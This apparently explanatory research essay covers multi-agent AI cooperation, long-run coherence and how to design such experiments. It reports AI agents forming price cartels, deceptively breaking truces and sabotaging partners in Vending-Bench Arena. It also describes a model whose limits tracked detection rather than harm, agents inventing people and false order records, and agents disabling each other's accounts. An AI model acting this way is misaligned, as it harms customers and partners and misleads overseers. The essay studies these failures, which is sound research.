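Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both do badly in a normal run, but for opposite reasons. Flash shares readily but is poor at asking and handing in. o3 evidently understands the task, since it does almost everything right when it is guaranteed replies, but it does badly when it has to supply the replies itself.

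Even moderate withholding can hold up a task here, because each task needs several pieces at once. In normal runs, o3 answered 60% of requests. If an agent lacks all four pieces and each request independently has a 60% chance of being answered, the agent gets all four on the first try only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

The row for o3-mini is harder to explain. In normal runs it answered 95% of requests, so it hardly looks unwilling, yet automating the requests cut its output from 50% to 17%. Its agents normally sent about two messages each per round, counting requests and replies together, while the ideal policy sends about eight. Automatic requests may therefore have given the agents more messages to handle than they would have sent one another. An agent that answers nearly every request when there are few, but only a small share when there are many, may have trouble keeping up,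 so the column meant to exclude competence may still reflect it. The method therefore separates the two kinds of failure well for Flash, fairly well for o3 and not very well for o3-mini.

Further evidence suggests that some of the withholding was deliberate. Yadav and colleagues read 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote before acting, and found that the weak performers often chose to withhold for strategic reasons, as if they were competing, though they acknowledge that such thoughts may be rationalisations of a choice rather than its cause. Stating the best policy explicitly roughly doubled the output of the models that lacked competence, while the models that had withheld information did better when offered a small bonus for sending it. The bonus wouldn't have helped much if the agents had failed to notice the requests.

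So o3's problem looks like a strange disposition. A selfish agent would be indifferent between sending and withholding, and an obedient one would send. Withholding makes sense only for an agent trying to do better than the others, and nobody had asked o3 to do that.

The paper tested 2025 models, most of which companies have since replaced. It also claims more broadly that capability doesn't predict cooperation, based on a correlation of 0.16 between the models' results and their scores on a popular public ranking. With eight models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a fairly strong relationship. The paper also found that a capable model often didn't help even though it understood the job and had nothing to lose by helping, and this result should last longer. The runs were only 20 rounds, which left little time for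 derailment, so longer coherence alone wouldn't have fixed this failure to help.

### Cartels and broken truces

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the vending-machine test, agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade goods and send money. TechFeed explains that the agents know their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs each machine. Because the machines share customers, every seller would do better if all kept prices high, but each gains by slightly undercutting the rest.

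Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to become notorious for its conduct there, in February 2026. Inc. reports that it organised a price cartel while competing against Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. According to Claude World, it recruited all three to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reports that it also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers. It was therefore undermining its partners as well as colluding with them.

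Later rounds produced some numbers:

| Model | Conduct | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Accepted invitations to collude, never started a cartel | 5 Arena runs |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted | the same 5 runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel | the same 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Broke 11 truces | 6 Arena runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke 2 truces | the same 6 runs |
| Kimi K3 | Broke 1 truce | the same 6 runs |

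Andon Labs also counted cartels in other business simulations that it runs internally. Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But Andon Labs also compared the share of emails in which each model tried to coordinate, and Fable 5's share was more than double Opus 4.8's.

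The counts for Opus 5 come from the July 2026 round, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes. Opus 5 noticed at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and later proposed similar arrangements anyway. It paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over the six runs, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lack of scruple didn't win it the contest. By TechFeed's figures, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. (The $11,182 that some reports give for Opus 5 is its single-player result.)

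Sol broke few truces, but one case was a textbook defection. In TechCrunch's account, which Reece (2026) quotes, all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to win the other agents' customers. An agent that had forgotten the agreement might have set any price, so a price one cent below $2.15 is hard to explain unless Sol remembered the agreed minimum.

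These agents weren't confused, at least not in the way that the original vending-machine agents were, but "failure of cooperation" describes their behavior poorly. Sellers in a cartel are cooperating with each other by conspiring to overcharge their customers. GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel, so it counts as a defector in the sellers' game even though it was the best-behaved model in the table. Sol's betrayal was dishonest, but it saved Sol's customers a cent a bottle. Researchers who hope that coherent agents will cooperate more should therefore specify with whom, since the ability to keep an agreement for months is just as useful for a cartel as for a fishery.

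### The prompt asked for much of this

In single-player runs, the agent was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). The Arena's instructions can be harsher. *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company, quotes the prompt from a round with Claude Mythos Preview, under which only the most profitable agents would continue operating after a year and the others would face shutdown. In the July round, according to TechRepublic, the mission was to make more money than the other models. The agents could report misconduct to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nothing happened.

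A contest like this changes the game more than it may seem to. Suppose that three agents sell 30 bottles a day between them, and that customers always buy the cheapest. At $2.15, each agent sells ten bottles and makes $6.50 a day. An agent that goes down to $2.14 sells all 30 and makes $19.20. If a price war then pushes everyone to $1.60, each makes $1.00. With T = 19.20, R = 6.50 and P = 1.00, keeping the agreement is worthwhile if

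δ ≥ (19.20 − 6.50)/(19.20 − 1.00) = 0.70,

where δ is now the chance that business continues for another day. For most of a simulated year δ is close to 1, so an agent that wanted to maximise its own profit should usually keep the truce until near the end.

Now suppose that the agent cares only about being ahead. Its payoff is its own profit minus the average of its rivals'. If all three keep the agreement, they make equal profits, so R = 0. If all three fight a price war, their profits are again equal, so P = 0 as well. The threshold becomes

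(T − 0)/(T − 0) = 1,

which no uncertain future can reach. An agreement that benefits everyone equally is worthless in a contest for first place, and the only sensible use for one is to break it. The real Arena isn't quite so stark, because two agents can still gain by ganging up on a third. But Opus 5's 11 broken truces and Sol's missing cent are roughly what the instructions reward, and they are weak evidence of how the same models would treat a partner if nobody had ranked them.

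Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. According to Andon Labs, Fable 5 considered not paying customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". It ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it does.

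Fable 5 didn't consistently treat the situation as a game. It talked about plausible deniability, which would have been pointless if it had been sure that there was nobody to deceive. This matters because an agent that thinks it is playing a game may deserve the same allowance we give poker players, since a person who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily a liar at work.

### Hidden dispositions or new ones?

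The worst conduct in the Arena clearly requires some coherence. Members of a cartel have to remember the price, watch their rivals and answer emails for months, and an agent that has derailed can't do that. The earlier agents might therefore have colluded too if they had stayed coherent for long enough.

Coherence isn't sufficient for collusion, though, because GPT-5.5 ran its machine through the same five contests and turned down every invitation to collude. Collusion also didn't rise steadily as the models became more capable. Andon Labs found less of it in Opus 4.8 than in earlier Claude models, and no deceptive conduct, then found more collusion again in Fable 5 less than two weeks later. Coherence can't have fallen and recovered quickly enough to explain that. The companies had changed how they trained the models, and each round also had a different set of rivals, which matters because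 an agent that would accept an invitation to collude won't reveal this if no rival sends one.

Even the apparent improvement in Opus 4.8 could have more than one cause. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes the model as more aligned than its predecessors but also as scared of getting caught. If it behaves well out of fear rather than because it doesn't want to cheat, it might cheat where it feels safe. Opus 5 raises a similar problem. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models a few days before the reports of its conduct in the Arena. Both findings can be true if the model rarely deceives people in general but often does so when instructed to beat its rivals.

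The memory experiments are better evidence, even though their models are much weaker, because they varied how much of the past an agent could see while keeping the model the same. They partly support the idea that limited memory hides failures to cooperate, since the same model often cooperated less when it saw more of the past. But going from no memory to two rounds increased cooperation in most cases, so better recall doesn't consistently raise or lower cooperation. o3 also withheld help in runs too short for coherence to matter much.

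The Arena could provide equally good evidence if someone kept the models and the rivals fixed and changed only the instructions. One set of runs would keep the contest, another would ask each agent to maximise its own profit, and a third would forbid price-fixing. TechRepublic mentions a separate benchmark on AI managers in which a plain instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested, which gives some reason to expect large differences. If Opus 5 stopped breaking truces once it no longer had to come first, the prompt would explain most of the 11 broken truces.

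## Working around the limits

Researchers who want to know what agents are disposed to do can design experiments in which coherence matters less. There are four main ways to do this:

| Design | What it keeps | What it removes | A question it can still answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short episodes | First moves and quick reactions | Slow learning, norms and reputations | Do agents retaliate after a first betrayal? |
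| A bounded window that shows only the last few rounds | The incentives of a long game | Old promises and old grudges | Do agents return a favour they can see? |
| A state record kept by the environment | A long run with correct facts | The work of remembering, and disputes over what happened | Do agents keep to a quota that is in front of them? |
| Single decisions from saved points of a long run | The situation the run had reached | Whatever would have followed the decision | Does changing one fact change the choice? |

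### Short episodes

Suppose that in each round there is a 0.2% risk that some agent derails. The chance of at least one derailment in n rounds is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is about 4% for a 20-round episode and 63% for a 500-round run. But if a norm takes 200 rounds to form, it can't appear in any of the short episodes, however clean they are. With a budget of 10,000 rounds, a researcher could choose between these designs:

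| Rounds per run | Runs | Expected runs without a derailment | Rounds after round 200 in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 480 | 0 |
| 300 | 33 | 18 | 100 |
| 500 | 20 | 7 | 300 |

The best run length for studying this norm is probably a little longer than the norm takes to form, but researchers often don't know how long that is until they have done some long runs.

Experiments with people show that short games can mislead. Gächter, Renner and Sefton had groups of three play a public goods game, and some groups could pay to punish cheats. In ten-round games, players who could punish earned 4.7 tokens less per round than players who couldn't, but in fifty-round games they ended up earning about 3 tokens more (Yong, 2008, *Why punishment is worth it in the end*). Engelmann and Nikiforakis stress that the punishment options were an important feature of this experiment, so the reversal may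 not hold for every kind of sanction.

The players knew how long their game would last, and those in the longer games contributed more and punished less from the start. A ten-round game therefore differs from the first ten rounds of a fifty-round game. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a known length also gives agents a reason to defect. Researchers can tell agents the length is open, but if they always stop at round 20, this works only while the agents believe them.

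Instructions can't replace experience, though. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024), Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay had groups of four play 40 rounds of a public goods game without telling them how many there would be. In some groups players could fine each other, and in others they could only send ratings of disapproval. The groups with fines contributed about 5 lab dollars more per round, out of a possible 80, over the first seven rounds, which could easily be chance, but 33 more over the last seven. Players apparently needed time to learn that disapproval had no consequences. The study had only 12 to 16 groups per condition, and one control condition produced high contributions that the researchers think were a fluke, but the late gap is too large to dismiss. In a review they cite, only three of 237 earlier public goods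 games ran for more than 30 rounds.

### Why not discard the derailed runs?

A researcher could instead run all 500 rounds and keep only the runs that stayed coherent. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs are peaceful and 40 end in conflict. Conflict produces more messages and more threats, so it may also cause more derailments, say in 50% of the runs with conflict and 10% of the peaceful ones:

| | All runs | Derailed | Kept |
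|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| In conflict | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Only 20 of the 74 remaining runs show conflict. The researcher would report a rate of 27% when the true rate is 40%.

The error can also create an effect where there is none. Suppose a second set of 100 runs adds a reminder of the rules, which leaves the amount of conflict unchanged but cuts derailments in the conflict runs to 10%. The researcher now keeps 54 peaceful runs and 36 with conflict, a conflict rate of 40%. The reminder seems to have raised conflict from 27% to 40%, although it only kept agents coherent. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn political scientists about the same mistake of dropping observations because of something the experiment could have affected.

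Discarding derailed runs is harmless if derailment is unrelated to what the agents are doing, but researchers would have to show that. A safer approach is to report every run and calculate how much the derailed ones could change the result. In the first example, if nobody knows how the 26 derailed runs would have turned out, the true rate of conflict lies somewhere in a wide range, from 20% to 46%. Researchers can also screen models for basic understanding before the experiment starts and the treatment can affect them.

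### Controlling what agents see

If the model is shown only a fixed number of recent rounds, a game can run for hundreds of rounds without the prompt growing, so the scaffold doesn't have to summarise anything. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama2, now a very old model, play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always defected. When the model could see the whole history, it learned to defect within about ten rounds, but then gradually returned to cooperating and cooperated fully after round 50. When it could see only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting to the end.

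Fontana and colleagues chose a window of ten rounds because windows of about that size produced the behaviour they expected. That is defensible when the opponent always defects, since defecting is then the only sensible reply. But when two agents play each other, nobody knows beforehand how they should behave, and the choice of window can determine the result. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of rounds when it could see one past round, 36% when it could see five and 23% when it could see ten. Researchers who use a window should therefore report results for several sizes.

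Giving agents different windows also changes which one exploits the other. When Liu and colleagues paired Llama-4-Scout agents in the trust game, the agent that saw two rounds cooperated 28 percentage points more often than the one that saw 80.

Windows are particularly bad for studying reputation. If agents in a population of ten meet at random, a ten-round window includes an earlier meeting with the current partner 69% of the time. In a population of a hundred, that falls to 10%, so most agents would be dealing with apparent strangers.

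A state record takes the opposite approach. The environment tracks the important facts and prints them every round, so they survive even if the scaffold drops the rest of the history. In an early version of Fontana and colleagues' prompt, Llama2 had to add up the scores itself and often got them wrong. Once the prompt included the totals, its answers about the state of the game were nearly perfect. Newer models can do the sums, but a record can still preserve a promise that compaction would otherwise lose. If the agent at the lake takes fourteen tonnes while the record shows the ten-tonne quota, a line missing from a summary can't be the reason.

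But printing the quota also reminds the agents of it, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept to it without reminders. The researcher also has to decide what to record, and a record that lists every broken promise but no apologies might start a feud. Mistakes in the record can do harm too, as when the simulated town prepared for a resident who existed only in the town hall's files.

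Some environments go further and carry out agreements automatically. In the fishery with self-executing laws, agents can't forget a law, but they can't break it either, so the experiment tests which agreements they make, not whether they keep them. Yadav and colleagues likewise automated requests and replies, which left agents in control of only half of each exchange.

### Testing decisions from saved points

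Researchers can also save a long run at an interesting moment, restore it many times, change one thing and compare the agents' choices. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) formally describes when such replays reveal the average difference between two choices. The replays depend on restoring the situation properly. *CHILL-Harness* (2026) saves the agent's context and recent memory, the state of the environment and tools, any intermediate work, and progress on the task.

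If the saved copy leaves out an agent's private notes, every replay will be wrong in the same way, no matter how many are run. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replays to train coding agents, reports that when replays were deliberately made noisy, averaging two instead of using one recovered about half a percentage point of performance. It also notes that averaging can't generally remove a systematic shift.

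Economists have a similar shortcut called the strategy method, in which people state what they would do in each possible situation instead of waiting to face one. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) covers 29 comparisons of this method with live play, 16 of which showed no difference. *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* (Chen and Schonger) shows that answers can differ significantly from live play when a decision in one situation affects how people value the outcome of another. Restored agents largely avoid this problem because each copy faces one situation and doesn't know about the others. They may still behave differently if they notice that the situation is artificial.

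### A vote on exile

The fatal fishery can't feed all five of its agents. They kept proposing to expel members and then voting against it, and Rehm used replays to investigate why. Before each vote, a program tried out the proposed law, and the ballot listed the law's immediate effects. Across all three fisheries, agents passed 1.6% of expulsion laws when the ballot named a victim and 7.1% when the law would expel someone only under conditions that hadn't yet arisen. But these were different laws, proposed in different circumstances, so something other than the ballot could explain the gap.

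Rehm therefore took one law that Mistral Small 4 agents had passed in a real run. If the stock fell to a certain level, the law cut every agent's catch to the minimum needed for survival and suspended anyone who still couldn't get by. Rehm edited the level so that the law either suspended one agent at once, with the victim's name on the ballot, or did nothing until the stock fell to 10 tons. In matching versions, the law protected the selected agent instead. Eight models voted on these and one further version under three levels of scarcity, for a total of 2,382 usable ballots. These are the shares of votes in favour:

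| | At once, agent named | Deferred, no agent named |
|---|---|---|
| Law removes the agent | 8.3% | 54.7% |
| Law protects the agent | 60.1% | 63.0% |

Deferral hardly affected support for the helpful law, so the models don't simply prefer laws that take effect later. Most voters also noticed the removal. Two-thirds of the reasons given on the deferred ballots mentioned it, and the share rose to 80% when voters saw the law's full code instead of a summary. The law and all the relevant facts were in one short prompt, so forgetting can't explain the votes.

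A follow-up tested the effects of the name and the timing separately and found that timing mattered more. Immediate removals got 15% support without a name and 9% with one, while deferred removals got 55% without a name and 33% with one. The name mattered mostly when it was the voter's own, which cut support for a deferred removal from 54% to 15%. Another agent's name cut it only from 56% to 51%.

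A law that removes somebody now is not equivalent to one that may never remove anybody, although Rehm calls them the same law in different forms. In the live runs, a removal followed 28 of the 31 laws that passed with a named victim but only 24 of the 66 deferred ones, so some of the 46-point gap may be a reasonable response to a smaller risk. The averages also combine very different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the deferred removal on all 60 ballots and the immediate one on none, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both almost every time.

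In a separate test with a simpler law, Rehm changed only a note at the top of the prompt. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, models voted for their own removal on 34% of ballots without a note. A note that praised sacrifice for the community and promised it would be rewarded raised this to 91%, and one telling them to put their own survival first cut it to 2.5%. The promised reward made the first note a strong incentive, but the range is still so wide that it is hard to describe the models' disposition towards sacrifice without specifying the instructions.

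### What a single vote leaves out

The 55% is a share of individual votes, not an estimate of how often a society would pass such a law. A replayed voter reads one prompt and votes once. It hasn't argued with its neighbours or promised anyone its support, and it won't have to fish beside the law's author next month. In a society that keeps running, agents might learn that deferred expulsions pass more easily and start deferring the ones they propose. An agent that narrowly escaped expulsion might take revenge.

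Passing the law might not save the group either. When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote in the fatal fishery, every expulsion law took effect, but only 15% of runs succeeded. That agent also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than the voting groups did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting. Still, the result shows that a large effect on votes doesn't have to produce a large effect on survival.

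Researchers can recover some of what is missing by letting the whole group continue from the saved point. *CounterPlay* (2026) does this with simulated traffic, restoring every driver's memory, changing one driver's style and letting the others react. Each driver gets the same random draws in every version, so luck is less likely to obscure the effect of the change. If researchers saved a lake at round 300 and ran it for 50 more rounds, they could see how agents treat a norm that had taken 200 rounds to form. At the earlier rate, the risk of a derailment in those 50 rounds would be about 10%.

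However, all of these continuations would share one past, so even a hundred of them would show only what one group might do next. At the same rate, only 55% of runs would reach round 300 without a derailment, so saving only those would bring back the selection problem.

Working around the limits is therefore sound when the question is what agents choose in a known state. It can show whether agents will respect a ten-tonne quota they can see, or forgive a neighbour who broke it last month. To find out whether five agents would have agreed on that quota, and whether it would have lasted 299 rounds, researchers still have to run those rounds.

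## Studying incoherence as a risk of deployed systems

An experiment can stop after 20 rounds, but an agent that manages a shop has to deal with the same suppliers and staff for months. Companies already run agents like this, often several together. Some researchers therefore study incoherence in its own right. They want to know how often deployed agents lose track of their situation, how the agents and people around them react, and how long it takes anyone to notice.

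### How one agent's lapse spreads

Suppose a bakery's agent promises a shop's agent a delivery of bread on Friday, and the bakery's scaffold then drops the promise from a summary. The shop's agent tells a café's agent that the bread is coming, and the café takes orders for sandwiches. On Friday no bread arrives, and the shop's agent has to decide whether the bakery forgot or cheated. If it assumes the bakery cheated and withholds payment for last week's bread, the bakery's agent, which has no record of the promise, sees a customer refusing to pay for no apparent reason.

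*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures like this into three kinds: miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, in which agents with different goals end up worse off than they needed to be; and collusion, in which agents cooperate where they should compete. It also names seven risk factors that make them more likely: problems of commitment and trust, network effects, destabilising dynamics, unequal information, selection pressures, weak security, and the emergence of goals or abilities that no single agent has.

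Incoherence isn't on the list. Hammond and colleagues leave out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single agent, and they discuss incompetence only where it contributes to one of the seven factors. Each step of the bread story fits one of them:

| What happens | Risk factor | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery's agent forgets its promise | Commitment and trust | An incompetent partner is as hard to rely on as a dishonest one |
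| The shop's agent passes on a false delivery date | Network effects | The error reaches agents that had no part in making it |
| The shop and the bakery punish each other | Destabilising dynamics | Each response provokes the next |

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents could make worse. A forgotten promise between two agents of the same firm may therefore be a passing problem, but between agents of rival firms it could start a dispute that both sides are skilled at pursuing.

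They also ran a small experiment on how errors accumulate. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite it answered ten factual questions about each original article. It got about 96% right at first and less than 60% by the eighth rewrite. Since (0.60/0.96)^(1/8) is about 0.94, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining accuracy. The model is very old and some of the prompts asked for humour, so the 6% can't be used to estimate the rate for current agents, but any steady loss compounds in the same way.

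How far a false report spreads depends on how many agents act on it. If each misled agent misleads R others on average, and R is below 1, the total number of agents affected by one lapse is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total is two agents when R is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Reducing R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total to five, which helps as much as doubling every agent's half-life. Researchers could estimate R by running the system twice, once with a promise deleted from one agent's memory and once with it intact, and comparing what the other agents do.

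### Agents that run real shops

For about a month in early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees ordered over Slack, and Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that on 31 March the agent claimed to have discussed restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs called Sarah. When a real employee pointed out that she didn't exist, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed that it had signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next morning it said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver products.

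It recovered after noticing that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting, which also never happened, where security staff told it that somebody had modified it as a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what started the episode or exactly why it ended. The threat did no lasting damage because the people acting as the supplier knew they were in an experiment. A supplier's agent might have believed the threat and started looking for other customers.

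By December 2025 the shop was doing much better. In a second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic describes switching to newer models, showing the agent what it had paid for its stock, and making it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic changed the models and the tools in the same period, so the results don't show how much each contributed, but it considers the required checks among the most effective changes.

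Anthropic also added a "CEO" agent to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved requests for leniency eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The CEO ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and missed many of the same problems. On some nights the two agents talked until morning about "eternal transcendence", and Anthropic eventually stopped these conversations with firmer prompts.

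Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes the same behavior across a wider set of deployments, covering seven vending machines, six models and more than 500 customers. Agents' language became more grandiose over time, especially when they wrote to each other. In one case, customers were waiting for refunds that only Andon Labs staff could issue, and the staff didn't reply for about half an hour. The CEO agent began writing about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many meaningless notes and tasks. In extreme cases, agents became so agitated that they stopped using their tools efficiently.

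Simple vending has since become routine. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, according to Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, the machine was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". But when about 25 journalists at Fortune gave another Andon Labs agent dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and noted that it had bought items when it hadn't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. The number of simultaneous jobs can evidently matter as much as the length of the run. The false notes would also have misled any other agent that relied on them.

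Andon Labs has moved on to larger businesses, where agents manage human staff. Luna, the agent managing its San Francisco store, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it before the dismissal. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café and has placed strange orders, including one for 3,000 rubber gloves. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes some of these orders to Mona losing track of earlier ones once they leave its context window.

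*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café earns. These figures don't measure incoherence, since a café can lack customers for many reasons.

### Forgetting, gullibility and bad judgement

The failures in stories like these look alike but have different causes. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent would have acted differently with the facts about its own past and situation in front of it. If so, it had lost coherence. If it had those facts but believed a stranger's false claim, it was gullible. If it had the facts and nobody fooled it, it chose badly.

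| Incident | Likely cause | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper recalls talking to a Sarah who doesn't exist | Lost coherence | Anthropic |
| Luna forgets a policy that it wrote | Lost coherence | Stan |
| The shopkeeper accepts one person's word for how a whole group voted, then announces that an employee is the new CEO | Gullibility | Anthropic |
| An agent sells a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 | Gullibility and bad judgement | Andon Labs |
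| The shopkeeper passes up $100 for drinks that cost $15 | Bad judgement | Anthropic |
| Mona buys 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggests cooking them in a high-speed oven | Bad judgement | Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* |

Some cases remain ambiguous. The first shopkeeper announced that it would abolish discount codes but offered them again within days. It may have forgotten its decision, or customers may have persuaded it a second time.

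Progress in resisting deception needn't bring progress in staying coherent for longer. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy however often the scout lied, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%. This suggests that at least one newer model is much harder to fool, but each episode had only ten to fifteen scored decisions, too few to show whether it also stays coherent for longer.

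Lying is even harder to distinguish from forgetting. Andon Labs' agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders, usually because the correct information no longer fitted in the context window or because the agent forgot to check. But one agent, running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, invented four people when somebody from Andon Labs asked who was on its pricing team. It had first noted in its private reasoning that it had no actual names to give. That reasoning shows the answer was fabricated, but another company's agent would see only the answer.

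Like a researcher reading a log of catches from the lake, an agent dealing with a stranger may be unable to tell whether a broken promise was deliberate or forgotten. Dishonest agents can exploit it by claiming to have forgotten if it forgives every broken promise, but if it punishes every one, it can start a feud over a line missing from a summary.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that agents are quick to suspect each other of sabotage. Three copies of a model each had to translate the same software into a different programming language, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs to shut down each other's work, although none had meant any harm at first. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus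 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or were still going after four hours. These agents remembered their goals, so this isn't incoherence, but it shows how agents might respond to another agent's innocent lapse.

### The AI Village

The shops mostly pair agents with human customers. In the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, agents from several companies work together. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed it as an outside observer. It began with four agents running for two hours a day, and a little over a year later it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat and documents. They spend one to three weeks on a goal, such as setting up merchandise stores or reducing global poverty.

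After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent summarises it. Sometimes it forgets something and repeats the work. Kozobarich thinks it is harder to detect when a summary keeps a conclusion but loses the doubts about it. For example, an agent that was fairly sure it had fixed a problem later reads that the problem is resolved. Within a session, agents often catch such mistakes by checking their action logs, but after several summaries only the conclusion remains. Other agents can then copy it into their own documents and base decisions on it. Something similar happened in one simulated town, where the survivors prepared for a resident who never arrived.

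Writing more down hasn't solved this. The agents write onboarding guides they don't show to newcomers and lists of lessons they later have to relearn. They can now search the Village's history, but they still don't use what they could learn from it. One agent in the original Vending-Bench never reread its own notes either, so the habit has persisted across several generations of models.

The Village is a field site, not a controlled experiment. Its goals and members keep changing, so it is more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for measuring how often it does.

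### How many lapses a fleet produces

If agents derail at a constant rate and have a half-life of h days, each has a chance of about ln 2/h of derailing on any given day. In a fleet of N agents whose owners restart derailed ones immediately, the expected number of derailments per day is

D = N × ln 2/h.

A fleet of 10,000 agents with a half-life of 100 days would have about 69 derailments a day (10,000 × 0.693/100). Doubling the half-life would halve that number, but doubling the fleet as well would bring it back to 69. Longer half-lives reduce the daily total only if fleets grow more slowly than half-lives do. If half-lives doubled every seven months and the fleet doubled every four, there would be about 169 derailments a day after a year. If half-lives doubled every four months and the fleet every seven, there would be about 28.

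Use can grow quickly. The Village went from 8 agent-hours a day to 216, a 27-fold increase. Derailments per day would stay constant only if half-lives, measured in running time, also grew 27-fold. That would take nearly five doublings, or 19 months even at the faster pace of one doubling every four months.

The total can rise without each user being worse off. The risk to an agent's trading partners depends on the share of agents that are derailed at any moment, which depends partly on how quickly somebody notices. At a half-life of 100 days, an agent runs for 144 days on average before it derails. If its owner takes three days to notice and restart it, about 2% of agents are derailed at any time, and about 4% of exchanges between two random agents involve at least one of them. Those percentages are the same for a hundred agents as for a million. Cutting the three days to a day and a half,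 or doubling the half-life, would roughly halve them.

Faster detection is therefore a worthwhile but difficult research goal. To save money, Andon Labs shows its monitoring agents only a short stretch of messages at a time, so they often can't tell whether a statement is true. The company also has a reasoning model periodically reread longer stretches, which catches more but takes longer.

Derailments can also occur in large clusters that a daily average doesn't show. Agents on the same model make similar choices, and in one of Anthropic's experiments 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. If a fleet's derailments all had a common cause that occurred once a month, an average of 69 a day would mean about 2,100 agents derailing at once.

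Older models increase the total number of derailments. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 agents run on a cheap model with a half-life of 10 days. Those 2,000 would produce 139 derailments a day, while the other 8,000 would produce 55. How long businesses keep such models in service could therefore matter more than how good the newest model is. The retirement dates of models in scientific papers are a poor guide to this, because a business may have other reasons to switch or stay. Mona's café suggests one reason to choose a weaker model, since a business that spends as much on tokens as it earns needs cheaper tokens.

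### The worst incidents involved coherent agents

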